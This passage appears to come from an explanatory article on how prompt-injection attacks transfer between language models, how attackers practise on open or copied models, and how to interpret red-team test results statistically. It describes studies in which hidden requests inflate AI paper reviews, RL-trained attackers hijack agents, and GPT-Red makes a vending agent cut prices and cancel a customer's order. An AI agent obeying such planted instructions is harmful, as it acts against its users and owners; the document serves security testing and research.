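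The overlap between two lists is the same whichever list comes first. GPT-5 fell for 80 attacks and DeepSeek-R1 for 273, and 71 attacks appear on both lists. The transfer rate from GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1 is therefore 71/80, or 88.8%, and the rate in the other direction is 71/273, or 26.0%. If N(s) is the number of successes on s, then for any two models

rate (s → t) / rate (t → s) = N(t) / N(s).

In this study, the transfer rate between two models depends on direction only because their lists of successful attacks differ in length. The average transfer rate in the table also falls at every step as the number of successful attacks rises.

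A high transfer rate does not show that the source model is robust. Llama 4 Maverick could complete only 22% of the ordinary tasks, and it probably escaped many attacks because it got lost before it could click on anything. Yet attacks that worked on it transferred slightly better than those that worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a far more competent agent, because so few attacks worked on Maverick in the first place.

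An attack that worked on either GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely as the average attack to work on the other. Across all 630 attacks, 43% worked on DeepSeek-R1, but among the 80 that worked on GPT-5, the share was about twice as high. Likewise, 13% of all the attacks worked on GPT-5, compared with 26% of the 273 that worked on DeepSeek-R1. An attacker who tried the texts on DeepSeek-R1 and kept only the successful ones would therefore have doubled their success rate against GPT-5, the most resistant model in the study. This result is less reassuring for the owner of a resistant model than the conclusion Korgul and colleagues draw.

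Some of the doubling comes from whether the attack used a button or a link, and has little to do with its wording. About half the tasks came with a button and the rest with a link, but buttons accounted for 77 of the 80 successes against GPT-5 and 191 of the 273 against DeepSeek-R1. Two models that both click buttons more readily than links will have overlapping lists of successful attacks even if they respond quite differently to the surrounding text. Chance also affects individual results. Korgul and colleagues ran the full set only once, and in one case Gemini 2.5 Flash followed a planted instruction in one run and ignored it in another with the same setup.

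The formula does not apply exactly to Dziemian and colleagues' results, because different models faced different attacks in the competition. But a similar effect probably occurred. Few attacks broke Opus, and those few would likely break most other models too.

### Attacks developed on one model and tried on another

In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks improved on one language model, the source model, work on others. The models' task was to review scientific papers. The researchers hid a request for a high rating in a paper, in white text that a human reader would not see. A language model then rewrote the request up to three times, guided by the resulting review. The researchers tried the best request from each source model on the other models, using 100 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The table gives the average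 rating, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Source of the hidden request | Rating by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Rating by DeepSeek-V3 | Rating by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden request | 7.03 | 7.06 | 5.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.00 | 9.84 | 6.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.82 | 10.00 | 5.88 |
| GPT-5 | 9.12 | 9.78 | 7.96 |

A request developed on GPT-5, the most resistant of the three models, raised DeepSeek-V3's rating by 2.72 points, while one developed on DeepSeek-V3 raised GPT-5's by only 0.15. The direction of this difference partly matches the other studies. These figures are changes in a rating, not success rates, so they cannot be compared with the percentages from those studies.

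Gemini is an exception to this pattern. It offered little resistance, giving every paper a perfect score under attack, but the request developed on it still raised GPT-5's rating by 1.04 points. That is nearly half of the 2.23 points gained with the request developed on GPT-5 itself. The Gemini request also worked slightly better on DeepSeek-V3 than the GPT-5 request did. An attacker with access to Gemini but not GPT-5 would still have gained a useful boost to GPT-5's rating, perhaps enough to change the decision on a borderline paper.

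It is hard to say why DeepSeek-V3 did so badly as a source, because each model served both as the practice target and as the writer of the request. GPT-5's request may have worked widely because GPT-5 writes better attacks, whichever model it practises on. The search on DeepSeek-V3 also had almost no time to improve its requests, because it stopped as soon as the reviewer gave a 10, which took 1.1 rounds on average. The experiment did not test how much an attacker would gain by continuing to work on a request after it had fooled this easy reviewer.

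DeepSeek-V3's weights are public, so its row in the table also tests transfer from an open-weight model to closed ones, although Zhou and colleagues accessed the model through an online service. There was almost no effect on GPT-5, but the rating rose by 1.79 points on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is also closed.

An attacker can also use an open-weight model's weights to search for better wording. Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, used this method on models that rank products for a shopper. They added a short passage to one product's description, choosing each word to move the product up the list while keeping the passage natural to read. They developed the passages on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. With no attack and the products in random order, Xing and colleagues would expect an average rank of 5.5.

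For cameras, the added passages brought the average rank to 3.37 on Llama. They worked about as well on three other small open-weight models, with averages between 3.32 and 3.92. On GPT-5.1 the average was 5.76, no better than without the passages. Xing and colleagues still write that the passages keep "partial" effectiveness on closed models, apparently because an older method did slightly worse, at 5.95, but they don't claim to compromise closed models reliably.

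This failure supports only a narrow conclusion. The passages were mild promotional text and often contained no instruction, so many of them are not prompt injections in the strict sense. Llama-3.1-8B is also much smaller than other open-weight models an attacker could use, such as Qwen3 VL 235B, which has roughly 30 times as many parameters. The experiment went from a small open model to a large closed one, and the change in size may have mattered more than the change in licence.

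Jailbreaks found on open models can work on closed ones. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 jailbreaks found on an open-weight OpenAI model worked 70% of the time on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but 17.5% of the time or less on two recent Claude models. These rates don't apply to prompt injection, but they are a reason not to assume that the poor results from Qwen and Llama hold for other target models.

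Whether a model is open or closed may be a poor guide to how well attacks found on other models work on it. Nova 1 Premier is closed, but the attacks in the competition set worked on it about as often as on Qwen, which is open. A company that builds its email assistant on a weak closed model gets no protection from attackers being unable to download the model.

### Test results that are partly transfer rates

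Some of the attack success rates that developers publish for new models also depend on transfer. Anthropic's coding test for Claude Opus 5 used Shade, an attacker that Gray Swan had optimised on earlier models. The 0.56% success rate therefore depends partly on how well Shade's methods work on Opus 5, and an attacker optimised on Opus 5 itself might do considerably better. The same is true of GPT-Red's results against GPT-5.6 Sol.

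Shade's attacks succeeded in 7.03% of attempts on Opus 4.8, twelve times the rate on Opus 5. The newer model may be more resistant, or Shade may be better tuned to the older one. If Gray Swan optimised Shade on Opus 4.8 or a close relative, that explains some of the difference. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because Opus 5 also did much better in the browser test, where the attacks came from professional red-teamers.

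For any model that the red-teamers did not attack, Gray Swan's newer benchmark also measures how often attacks found on other models transfer to it. According to the passage in Schneier on Security, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 5.9% on Sonnet 5, so the two models look about equally resistant. In the coding test with Shade, the success rate per attempt was more than 20 times as high for Opus 4.8 as for Sonnet 5. Much of this disagreement may arise because the benchmark includes settings other than coding and counts success within 15 attempts rather than per attempt. Where the attacks came from could also explain some of it, but the published figures don't separate these causes.

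A company that tests a new model with attacks found on other models can find out how much those attacks miss. It can have a few skilled people attack the new model for a week, then rerun the attacks they find alongside the borrowed ones and compare the results. If the new attacks succeed in scenarios where every borrowed one failed, the borrowed set's low success rate came at least partly from the choice of attacks.

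## Why attacks transfer, and what practice on other models gives an attacker

Two language models from different companies share no parameters, so it isn't obvious why a planted email that hijacks one would also hijack the other. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which matter to the owner of an email assistant because they suggest which models an attacker could usefully practise on before targeting it.

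### Similar training

Developers train their models on much of the same public text and then teach them to follow instructions, so the models may end up with the same weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues favour this explanation, citing the template that one contestant used successfully on nine models. They suggest that the weakness lies in something the major models share, such as their training to follow instructions. They also had a language model sort the competition's attempts by strategy. Text that imitates a model's own reasoning did comparatively well against OpenAI's models, Claude models and open-weight models. Other strategies worked well on only some of these groups, so each group seems to have weaknesses of its own too.

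If training is the cause, models from the same developer should share more weaknesses than models from different ones. Some evidence comes from the earlier competition behind Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, in which participants submitted 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*). According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, one of these attacks succeeded 58% of the time on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. This is only one striking example, and the same article reports that attacks usually worked on other developers' models too.

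The web-agent results of Korgul and colleagues suggest the opposite. Of the 80 attacks that worked on GPT-5, 72 also worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, but only 65 worked on GPT-OSS-120B. Yet GPT-OSS-120B has the same developer as GPT-5, and more attacks worked on it overall than on Claude. GPT-5 and Claude both clicked planted buttons far more often than planted links, which may explain part of the overlap between them.

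### Similar internal representations

A model converts each prompt into long lists of numbers, its internal representation, before it produces an answer. Two models that represent text similarly might misread the same attack in the same way. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this idea with jailbreaks on 20 open-weight models from three families. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which 100 others it represented most similarly to each one. They called these the prompt's neighbours, and compared two models by how far their neighbours overlapped:

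similarity = (neighbour pairs found in both models) / (neighbour pairs found in at least one).

They then ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model, ten times each. For each pair of models, they measured how well a jailbreak's average score on one predicted whether it would work on the other. The prediction was good for every pair of very similar models but varied from good to poor for less similar pairs, so high similarity seems to be sufficient for transfer but not necessary.

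Similar models often come from the same family and have similar training data, so this result alone can't separate the effect of representations from that of training. A second experiment is closer to a causal test. In each of three pairs of models from different families, Angell and colleagues trained one model, the student, to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks that worked on the student succeeded more often on the imitated model after this training than before. The imitated model hadn't changed, so the training had made the student more useful for finding attacks on the other model.

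This experiment also supports another explanation, that models share weaknesses when developers train them on one another's outputs. The student's training data included none of the other model's answers to harmful requests, so ordinary answers must be enough to make the two models more alike. It is less clear whether the same holds for prompt injection, since an injection need not ask for anything that a model is trained to refuse.

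### Ordinary persuasion

Attacks might also transfer because they rely on persuasion that would work on both people and models. Korgul and colleagues wrote 35 texts, each combining one of seven principles of human persuasion, such as appeals to authority, with one of five established ways of manipulating language models. Each principle appeared in 14.3% of the texts, but appeals to what other people do accounted for 18.1% of the 948 successes, and appeals to a shared identity for 10.4%. The choice of principle therefore made some difference, though the most successful one was appeals to what others do against GPT-5 and appeals to authority against DeepSeek-R1. Every text used some form of persuasion, so the experiment can't show whether persuasive texts transfer better than plain instructions.

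An attacker can use a string of odd tokens fitted to one model's parameters instead of a persuasive message. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared a method that produces such strings with one in which a language model writes and revises readable messages. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the strings succeeded 24.1% of the time and the readable messages 45.2%. At least with these methods and a modest computing budget, an attacker who writes readable text does not have to accept a lower success rate on the model he practises on.

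Readable wording doesn't guarantee transfer, though. Xing and colleagues developed natural-sounding promotional passages on a small Llama model, but the passages had no effect on GPT-5.1.

### Why attacks carry over from robust models to weaker ones

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weak models often rely on simpler tricks. In a simple version of this idea, every attack has a strength, every model has a resistance, and an attack succeeds when its strength exceeds the model's resistance. Any attack that breaks a robust model would then break all weaker ones. An attack that breaks a weak model may be only just strong enough, and would often fail on a robust one.

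Similar representations can't explain why attacks transfer better in this direction, because the similarity between two models is the same both ways. Shared training and imitation can explain why two models share weaknesses, but they also don't imply that attacks should transfer better one way than the other. Persuasion predicts the direction only if some texts are more persuasive than others to every model, which makes it a form of the strength explanation.

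Weak targets fall to more attacks whatever makes attacks transfer, so a fair test takes attacks that worked on different models and compares how well they work on the same target. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell for 30% of all the attacks that Korgul and colleagues tried. If models had nothing in common, it would also have fallen for about 30% of the attacks that worked on any other model. If an attack's strength were all that mattered, it would have fallen for all of those that worked on GPT-5 and 70% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. The actual figures were 79% and 54%. Strength seems to account for much of the pattern, though some of that apparent strength is the advantage of buttons over links. Quirks of individual models could explain the remaining gap.

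### A hundred attempts with a 1% chance each

Practising on an open-weight model costs little, and the owner of the eventual target can't see it happening. Suppose a criminal develops 100 planted emails on such a model, and each has a 1% chance of working on the email assistant. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 63%.

The true figure is probably lower because the emails are likely to resemble one another. If they are ten groups of ten near-copies, and each group succeeds or fails as a whole, the criminal has only ten independent chances, and the probability falls to about 10%. If all 100 are variations on one idea, it could be as low as 1%. The criminal still averages one success in every case, but the successes are clustered when the emails are related. The competition's largest group of near-identical attacks, 63 texts by one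 person, suggests that such clustering is common.

The emails also share a target. Suppose each email has a 2% chance of working against half of all assistants and no chance against the other half. The average chance per email is still 1%, but the probability of at least one success against a randomly chosen assistant is about 43%, even if the emails are otherwise unrelated. A criminal who doesn't care whose mailbox he gets into can move on to the next assistant.

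In this example, if the assistant blocks the sender after three emails, his chance of success drops from 63% to about 3%. But this limit doesn't stop him from practicing on other models beforehand. If practice raises his chance per email from 1% to 20%, three independent emails give him a 49% chance of success.

### What practice on other models can achieve

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, provide evidence that practice can improve an attacker this much. They trained a small open-weight model to write injections, rewarding it when they worked. Against a robust target, every early attempt fails and the attacker learns nothing. The training compares K attempts at the same scenario, and it can only learn from a group that contains both a success and a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of such a group is

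1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K.

In a group of ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 1% if each attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time, and about 40% if each succeeds 5% of the time. Yin and colleagues therefore trained the attacker on a series of increasingly robust OpenAI models, choosing each so that the attacker already had some success against it. The last was GPT-5.6 Terra, against which the attacker eventually succeeded within ten attempts in 45.0% of scenarios. Two existing methods that trained directly on Terra never succeeded.

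They then tested the trained attacker on six models it had never practised on, and it wrote ten injections for each scenario. The scenarios came from AgentDyn, a public test suite of 560 scenarios, and the attacker had trained on those involving the code-hosting site GitHub. The last three columns show success within ten attempts.

| Target | One attempt, all scenarios | All scenarios | GitHub | Daily life | Shopping |
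|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% | 80.0% | 47.0% | 15.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% | 46.7% | 35.5% | 25.0% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% | 43.9% | 20.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% | 25.6% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% | 97.0% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% | 80.0% | 97.5% | 82.8% |

(SecOPD is extra training against adaptive injections.) Before the attacker was trained, it failed in every scenario on five of these models and succeeded in 0.2% of scenarios on Muse Spark. A company that allowed only one attempt against an agent built on GPT-6 Luna would have been safe from the untrained attacker, but the trained one succeeded in about a fifth of single attempts. The overall figures somewhat overstate the attacker's ability because they include the GitHub scenarios it had trained on. In the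 shopping scenarios, its success rate on GPT-6 Luna within ten attempts was only 15.0%.

The attacker in this experiment could use skill from earlier practice to write a new injection for each scenario, whereas Dziemian and colleagues reran fixed texts. Its results are therefore not transfer rates in the earlier sense, but they show that collections of old attacks can underestimate what a practised attacker might do to a new model.

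More reassuringly, Hofer and colleagues found that attacks optimised on small open-weight models did not transfer to GPT-5, and they consider the need for access to the target a "meaningful barrier". The small models had about four billion parameters, and even attacking GPT-5 directly succeeded only about 5% of the time. Yin and colleagues also found that practice on a weak model achieves little by itself. An attacker that trained first on GPT-4o mini and then on GPT-5.6 Luna, a less robust model in the same family as Terra, succeeded in 1.4% of scenarios against Luna. An attacker that started with GPT-5 nano instead succeeded in 87.5%.

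The two studies are therefore compatible. A criminal probably gains little from practising on a small open model alone, and much more from practising on a series of models that ends with a robust one. Yin and colleagues practised on models that OpenAI hosts, so OpenAI could in principle have noticed the attacks, but the owner of an assistant built on Gemini could not have. Their study didn't test whether a series of only open-weight models would work as well.

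An attacker who practices on other models also doesn't learn what the user will ask. When Korgul and colleagues changed up to a fifth of each text to mention the user's task, the success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food-delivery task. These were the two most vulnerable tasks by their account, and the samples were small. But many people ask an email assistant to summarize their mail, so an attacker could guess that task.

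### Practising on a copy

Practice is most useful when the attacker has a close copy of the target. OpenAI used GPT-Red, its automated attacker, on a vending machine agent in its office that an outside firm, Andon Labs, had built. GPT-Red had a description of the system and access to a simulated agent that closely mirrored the live one. It could send attacks to the simulated agent, see which tools the agent used in response, and revise them.

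GPT-Red then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and work on new safeguards was under way when it published the result in July 2026.

The case shows that an attacker can do nearly all the experimenting out of the owner's sight. It gives no success rate and involves only one agent. It also provides little evidence about transfer between different models, because the simulation was so close to the original. An attack should succeed about as often on the original as on an exact copy. Success on a different model doesn't justify the same expectation, as the failure of Qwen's attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 showed.

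Some practice targets fall between a copy and an unrelated model. A company may fine-tune a public model, or train it further for its own purposes, and an attacker can practise on the public original. *One Leak Away* (2025) studied this case with jailbreaks. Its classifiers used the original model's internal representations to predict, with about 75% accuracy, which jailbreaks would work on a fine-tuned version that the classifiers hadn't seen. A new release can also resemble its predecessor. Yin and colleagues trained their attacker further on Muse Spark 1.2 until it succeeded in 82.3% of scenarios. It then succeeded in 73.9% on Muse Spark 1.3 without more practice, although Meta had reported that the new version resisted injections better.

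An attacker can get a copy of many products to practice on by opening an account. He can send emails with planted instructions to his own mailbox and watch what the assistant does. A limit on how many emails a stranger may send to someone else's mailbox won't stop him, though the product's owner can see this practice in the logs if anyone is looking for it. An assistant that a company has built for its own staff is harder to copy, because the attacker may be able to rent the same model but has to guess at the instructions, tools and safeguards around it.

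### Which attacks a test should borrow

A company testing its email assistant should include attacks that other people found on other models, because criminals can use them too. It should give priority to attacks that broke the most robust models. The few attacks found on Opus 4.5 worked widely on other models, so a small set like this can expose weaknesses that a much larger set from a weak model might miss.

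If attacks developed on a weak model fail, the company has learned little about its assistant's safety. A tester who trained an attacker on GPT-4o mini before turning to GPT-5.6 Luna would have succeeded in only 1.4% of scenarios and thought Luna almost immune, but a better-prepared attacker succeeded in 93.8%. Yin and colleagues check whether an attacker ever succeeds against the next model before training it on that model, and testers can use the same check to interpret a poor result. If the borrowed attacks never succeed, the tester should try attacks developed on models of intermediate robustness before drawing conclusions about the assistant.

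Attacks developed on other models are also a good starting point for new ones. Against Muse Spark 1.2, the attacker that had practised on OpenAI's models succeeded in 35.5% of scenarios, and further training on Muse Spark raised this to 82.3%. A company that only reran attacks that had worked on other models would have missed more than half of the scenarios that the attacker could break after this further training.

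### Publishing only 95 attacks

Publishing successful attacks is risky for the same reason. Dziemian and colleagues released the competition's test environment and 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. They gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and gave the full data to the UK's AI Security Institute and to CAISI, which had partnered with Gray Swan on the competition. Anyone else can request an evaluation on the full benchmark but won't receive the text of the attacks.

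This caution is reasonable because developers can't quickly remove a weakness that many models share, and criminals could have used the attacks on robust models against weaker ones. The 95 are less dangerous, though perhaps not harmless. The rerun included ten closed models and tried each attack only once on each, so an attack with a 5% chance of success on each would still fail on all ten about 60% of the time.

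The restriction also has drawbacks. A company that tests its assistant with the 95 public attacks should expect few to succeed, because the organisers chose attacks that had failed on closed models. Independent researchers can't examine the attacks that transferred best, so they can't easily find out why those attacks work. Even the developers received an incomplete set. Amazon, which helped to design the scenarios, could study the attacks on its own Nova models but not those that broke Opus, although the attacks on Opus are a serious threat to Nova. An evaluation on the full benchmark would measure how often those attacks succeed, but the result would be less useful for fixing the problem.

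Withholding attack texts protects less once attackers can generate new ones. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal for this reason, but Yin and colleagues have released the code for their method. They argue that tests with weak attackers create a false sense of security, and their results support this. Their code gives both independent testers and criminals a much stronger means of attack than the 95 public texts.

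## What can be concluded when testing finds few or no attacks

Suppose a company tests the right system with strong attackers, adds the best attacks found on other models, and still finds nothing that works. This result is less conclusive than finding an attack would have been. A single planted email that makes the assistant forward a private document proves that the assistant has a weakness, provided the judge was right. If every attack fails, the testers know only that the attacks they tried didn't work. To prove that no attack works, they would have to try every text that fits in an email. Fifty words from a vocabulary of 10,000 already allow 10^200 combinations, though most are gibberish.

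Failures do support a weaker claim about how often attacks of the same kind succeed.

### An upper limit after zero successes

Assume that every trial succeeds with the same probability p and that no trial affects another. The probability that all n trials fail is then (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, we rule out every p that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains satisfies

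(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the upper limit on the attack success rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. Testers therefore need about 3,000 attempts without a success to claim that fewer than one in a thousand succeeds, and about three million to claim fewer than one in a million.

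Browser attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 scenarios when it ran with auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. If each scenario counts as one trial, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is roughly 3/129, or about 2.3%. Even if attackers could succeed in 1% of such scenarios, a test of this size would find no successful attacks 27% of the time. The result is therefore far from enough to support The Decoder's headline that Opus 5 "may have solved" browser-based prompt injection.

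Counting all 1,290 attempts, ten per scenario, would reduce the limit to 3/1,290, or 0.23%. But this smaller limit is valid only if the ten attempts in a scenario are independent, and Anthropic's results without safeguards suggest that they aren't. In those results, about 48 of the 1,290 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. If those successes had been scattered at random, they would have landed in about 40 scenarios, but they all fell in 11. A scenario that resists the first attempt will probably resist the next nine, so those nine add little information. The 2.3% limit requires the scenarios to be independent of one another, but not the attempts within them, because the share of attempts that succeed can never exceed the share of scenarios with at least one success.

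A company also can't raise n by testing the same scenarios again. Opus 5 had a second clean result with thinking off, but both runs used the same 129 scenarios, so they don't count as 258 trials.

The difference between zero successful attacks and one is smaller than it looks. Attacks on Opus 4.8 with auto mode succeeded in one of the 129 scenarios, which gives an upper limit of 3.6% on the success rate. The results without safeguards are good evidence that Opus 5 is more resistant than Opus 4.8, but the results with auto mode add almost nothing to that evidence.

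### Attacks outside the limit

The limit applies to further tests in which similar people attack similar scenarios with ten attempts each. Users' real tasks differ from the scenarios Anthropic selected, so attacks on them could succeed more or less often.

An upper limit calculated for one attack applies only to that attack, and even another fixed attack can exceed it. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small open-weight models to resist injections and then ran five fixed attacks on them, each in 420 scenarios from the AgentDojo suite. On their version of Llama-3.1-8B, four of the attacks never succeeded, so the upper limit for each of those is about 0.7%. The fifth, which imitates the markers that separate one speaker's words from another's, succeeded in nine scenarios, or 2.14%.

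An attacker who searches for the worst case differs even more from one who picks attacks at random. The limit applies to the average success rate of the attacks testers might have drawn, which can be tiny even if a few attacks succeed every time. If one wording in a million hijacks the assistant, 1,290 random wordings will almost certainly all fail. But an adaptive attacker may need far fewer than a million attempts, as Nasr and colleagues' search against GPT-5 Mini showed. Anthropic describes its browser test as adaptive, but ten attempts leave little room to adapt, and the GPT-5 Mini search typically needed dozens of queries before its first success.

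### Whether the testers have run out of attacks

The rate of new successes during a long test is another clue. If a system had only a few weaknesses, testers would find most of them early, and a graph of total successes against attempts would flatten. Dziemian and colleagues plotted these curves for the public competition, and they were still rising at the end, after about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 19,600 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

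However, the curves don't show that contestants kept finding new weaknesses. The organisers removed only exact duplicates on the same model and scenario, so an attack with one word changed counted as another success. One contestant's 63 near-identical attacks raised the totals as much as 63 separate discoveries would have. A flat stretch can be misleading too. The curve for Meta's SecAlign levelled off midway through the competition because the model was temporarily unavailable.

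A curve of the number of distinct techniques would be more informative. The Good–Turing estimate uses such counts to predict the chance that the next successful attack will use a new technique. If 200 successful attacks use 30 techniques, and 12 of those techniques appear only once, the chance is about 12/200, or 6%. Like the 3/n limit, this estimate assumes that the next attacker resembles the previous ones.

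Contestants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 main scenarios. If they spread their attempts evenly, each of the other 24 withstood about 320 attempts, which puts the upper limit on its attack success rate at about 0.9% per attempt. That is higher than the model's 0.5% average, so an unbroken scenario isn't necessarily harder than average. If all 37 had been equally hard, about seven would have remained unbroken by luck. So most of the 24 are probably harder than average, but we can't tell which ones from the results.

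### A larger collection of attacks and a weaker defence

He and colleagues compared two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which both use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. Each tool attacked Qwen3-4B in AgentDyn's 560 scenarios. PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75% of the scenarios and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded at least once in 33.39% and produced 4,282.

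The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection and attacked both copies in 40 AgentDojo scenarios. They used three methods that neither copy had been trained on: the fixed attack that imitates speaker markers, and two automated searches with about 250 attempts per scenario. The most successful method hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

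They repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method, in which the model learns to copy the actions it takes when there is no attack. They also tested a third collection, from their own tool, PIPETTE. The table shows how many of the 40 scenarios the most successful method broke, with the size of the collection in brackets.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
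|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 (4,282) | 19 (7,132) | 8 (8,299) |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 (4,282) | 5 (7,132) | 1 (8,299) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 (1,671) | 11 (1,783) | 4 (2,112) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying | 6 (1,671) | 8 (1,783) | 2 (2,112) |

PISmith's collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons with RL-Hammer, but this is thin evidence. The largest difference is eight scenarios, which isn't statistically significant in a standard test that treats the two results as independent. The other differences are only one or two scenarios, and in one of those comparisons RL-Hammer's collection produced the weaker defence. On Llama the two collections were almost the same size. The training method mattered more than the choice between these two collections, since PISmith's attacks led to 19 broken scenarios with one method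 and five with the other. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* points out that the team chose the 40 scenarios because simple attacks had already worked in them on the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The percentages therefore describe known weak spots.

He and colleagues think that PISmith's collection contained many versions of a few techniques. Both older tools reward the attacking model for succeeding, so a model that finds a working technique tends to reuse it across scenarios. They also encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their attacker could satisfy this measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

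To check this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe the technique behind each successful attack and used software to reduce the descriptions to a list of recurring techniques. Another model then graded, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks new to the tools. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stalled or fell early in training. Adding attacks to a collection can't remove techniques from it, so any fall must come from how the software builds the list. He and colleagues suggest that frequent techniques may have crowded out rare ones. According to Help Net Security, they haven't compared the grader with human judgement, and they don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the weaker defence.

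PIPETTE rewards its attacker for successful attacks that the current list of techniques can't explain. Its score on Qwen3-4B reached about 0.60, and its collection of attacks, which was also the largest, gave the best defence in all four rows of the table. A large number of attacks therefore does no harm in itself, but the number alone is a poor guide to how many techniques a test has covered.

The same applies to failed attempts. Ten thousand failures with one technique are barely more informative about other techniques than a single failure.

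### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

When no attack has worked, testers may still be able to measure how close each one came. A model's output is partly random, so a model that refuses a request 9,999 times may give a harmful answer the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) relies on this randomness and calls the chance that a request gets a harmful answer its elicitation probability. Most of the danger often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of requests is likely to contain a more dangerous one.

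Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that one request in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

−ln p(n) ≈ C · n^(−c).

They estimate the constants C and c from the ten highest probabilities in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests gets a harmful answer once in a million tries, and the most dangerous of 1,000 gets one once in 10,000 tries. The left side of the formula then falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, the most dangerous of 10,000 will get a harmful answer about 0.2% of the time, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 1.7%.

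Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could read directly from the model. They then used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. About a third of all forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake. In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled at least 100 answers to each request and counted any that contained a telling keyword. In three-quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

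The method assumes that requests in use come from the same source as those in the test. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt, and they acknowledge that real ones may. The method also assumes that the ten highest probabilities are typical of the rare cases that matter. If an untested technique works in a completely different way, testers may see no sign of it in the tested requests. Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts only up to about 100,000 requests, but deployed models receive billions.

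In Anthropic's browser test, all 1,290 attempts on Opus 5 with auto mode failed, so every observed success rate is zero and there is nothing to extrapolate from. Anthropic could repeat each attack thousands of times, or measure the probability that the model assigns to the harmful action. Measuring the probability would take less compute, but it would leave out the classifier that blocks dangerous actions after the model has chosen them.

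### A proof that a successful prompt exists

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask whether training can make a model safe against every prompt. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training that makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it always leaves some prompt that brings it back. They treat the model P as a mixture of two text generators:

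P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad generator before the model has read anything. A prompt s changes the odds between the two generators, much as evidence changes the odds between two suspects. The odds on the bad one become

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

Wolf and colleagues assume that each further sentence written by P₋ adds, on average, more than some fixed amount β to the logarithm of the second ratio. However small α is, enough such sentences will make the bad generator dominate. On a scale of behaviour from −1 to +1, the model comes within ε of the bad generator's guaranteed level after a prompt of

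(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

sentences. If α is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, five sentences are enough. Making the bad generator a thousand times rarer would add only about one and a half sentences.

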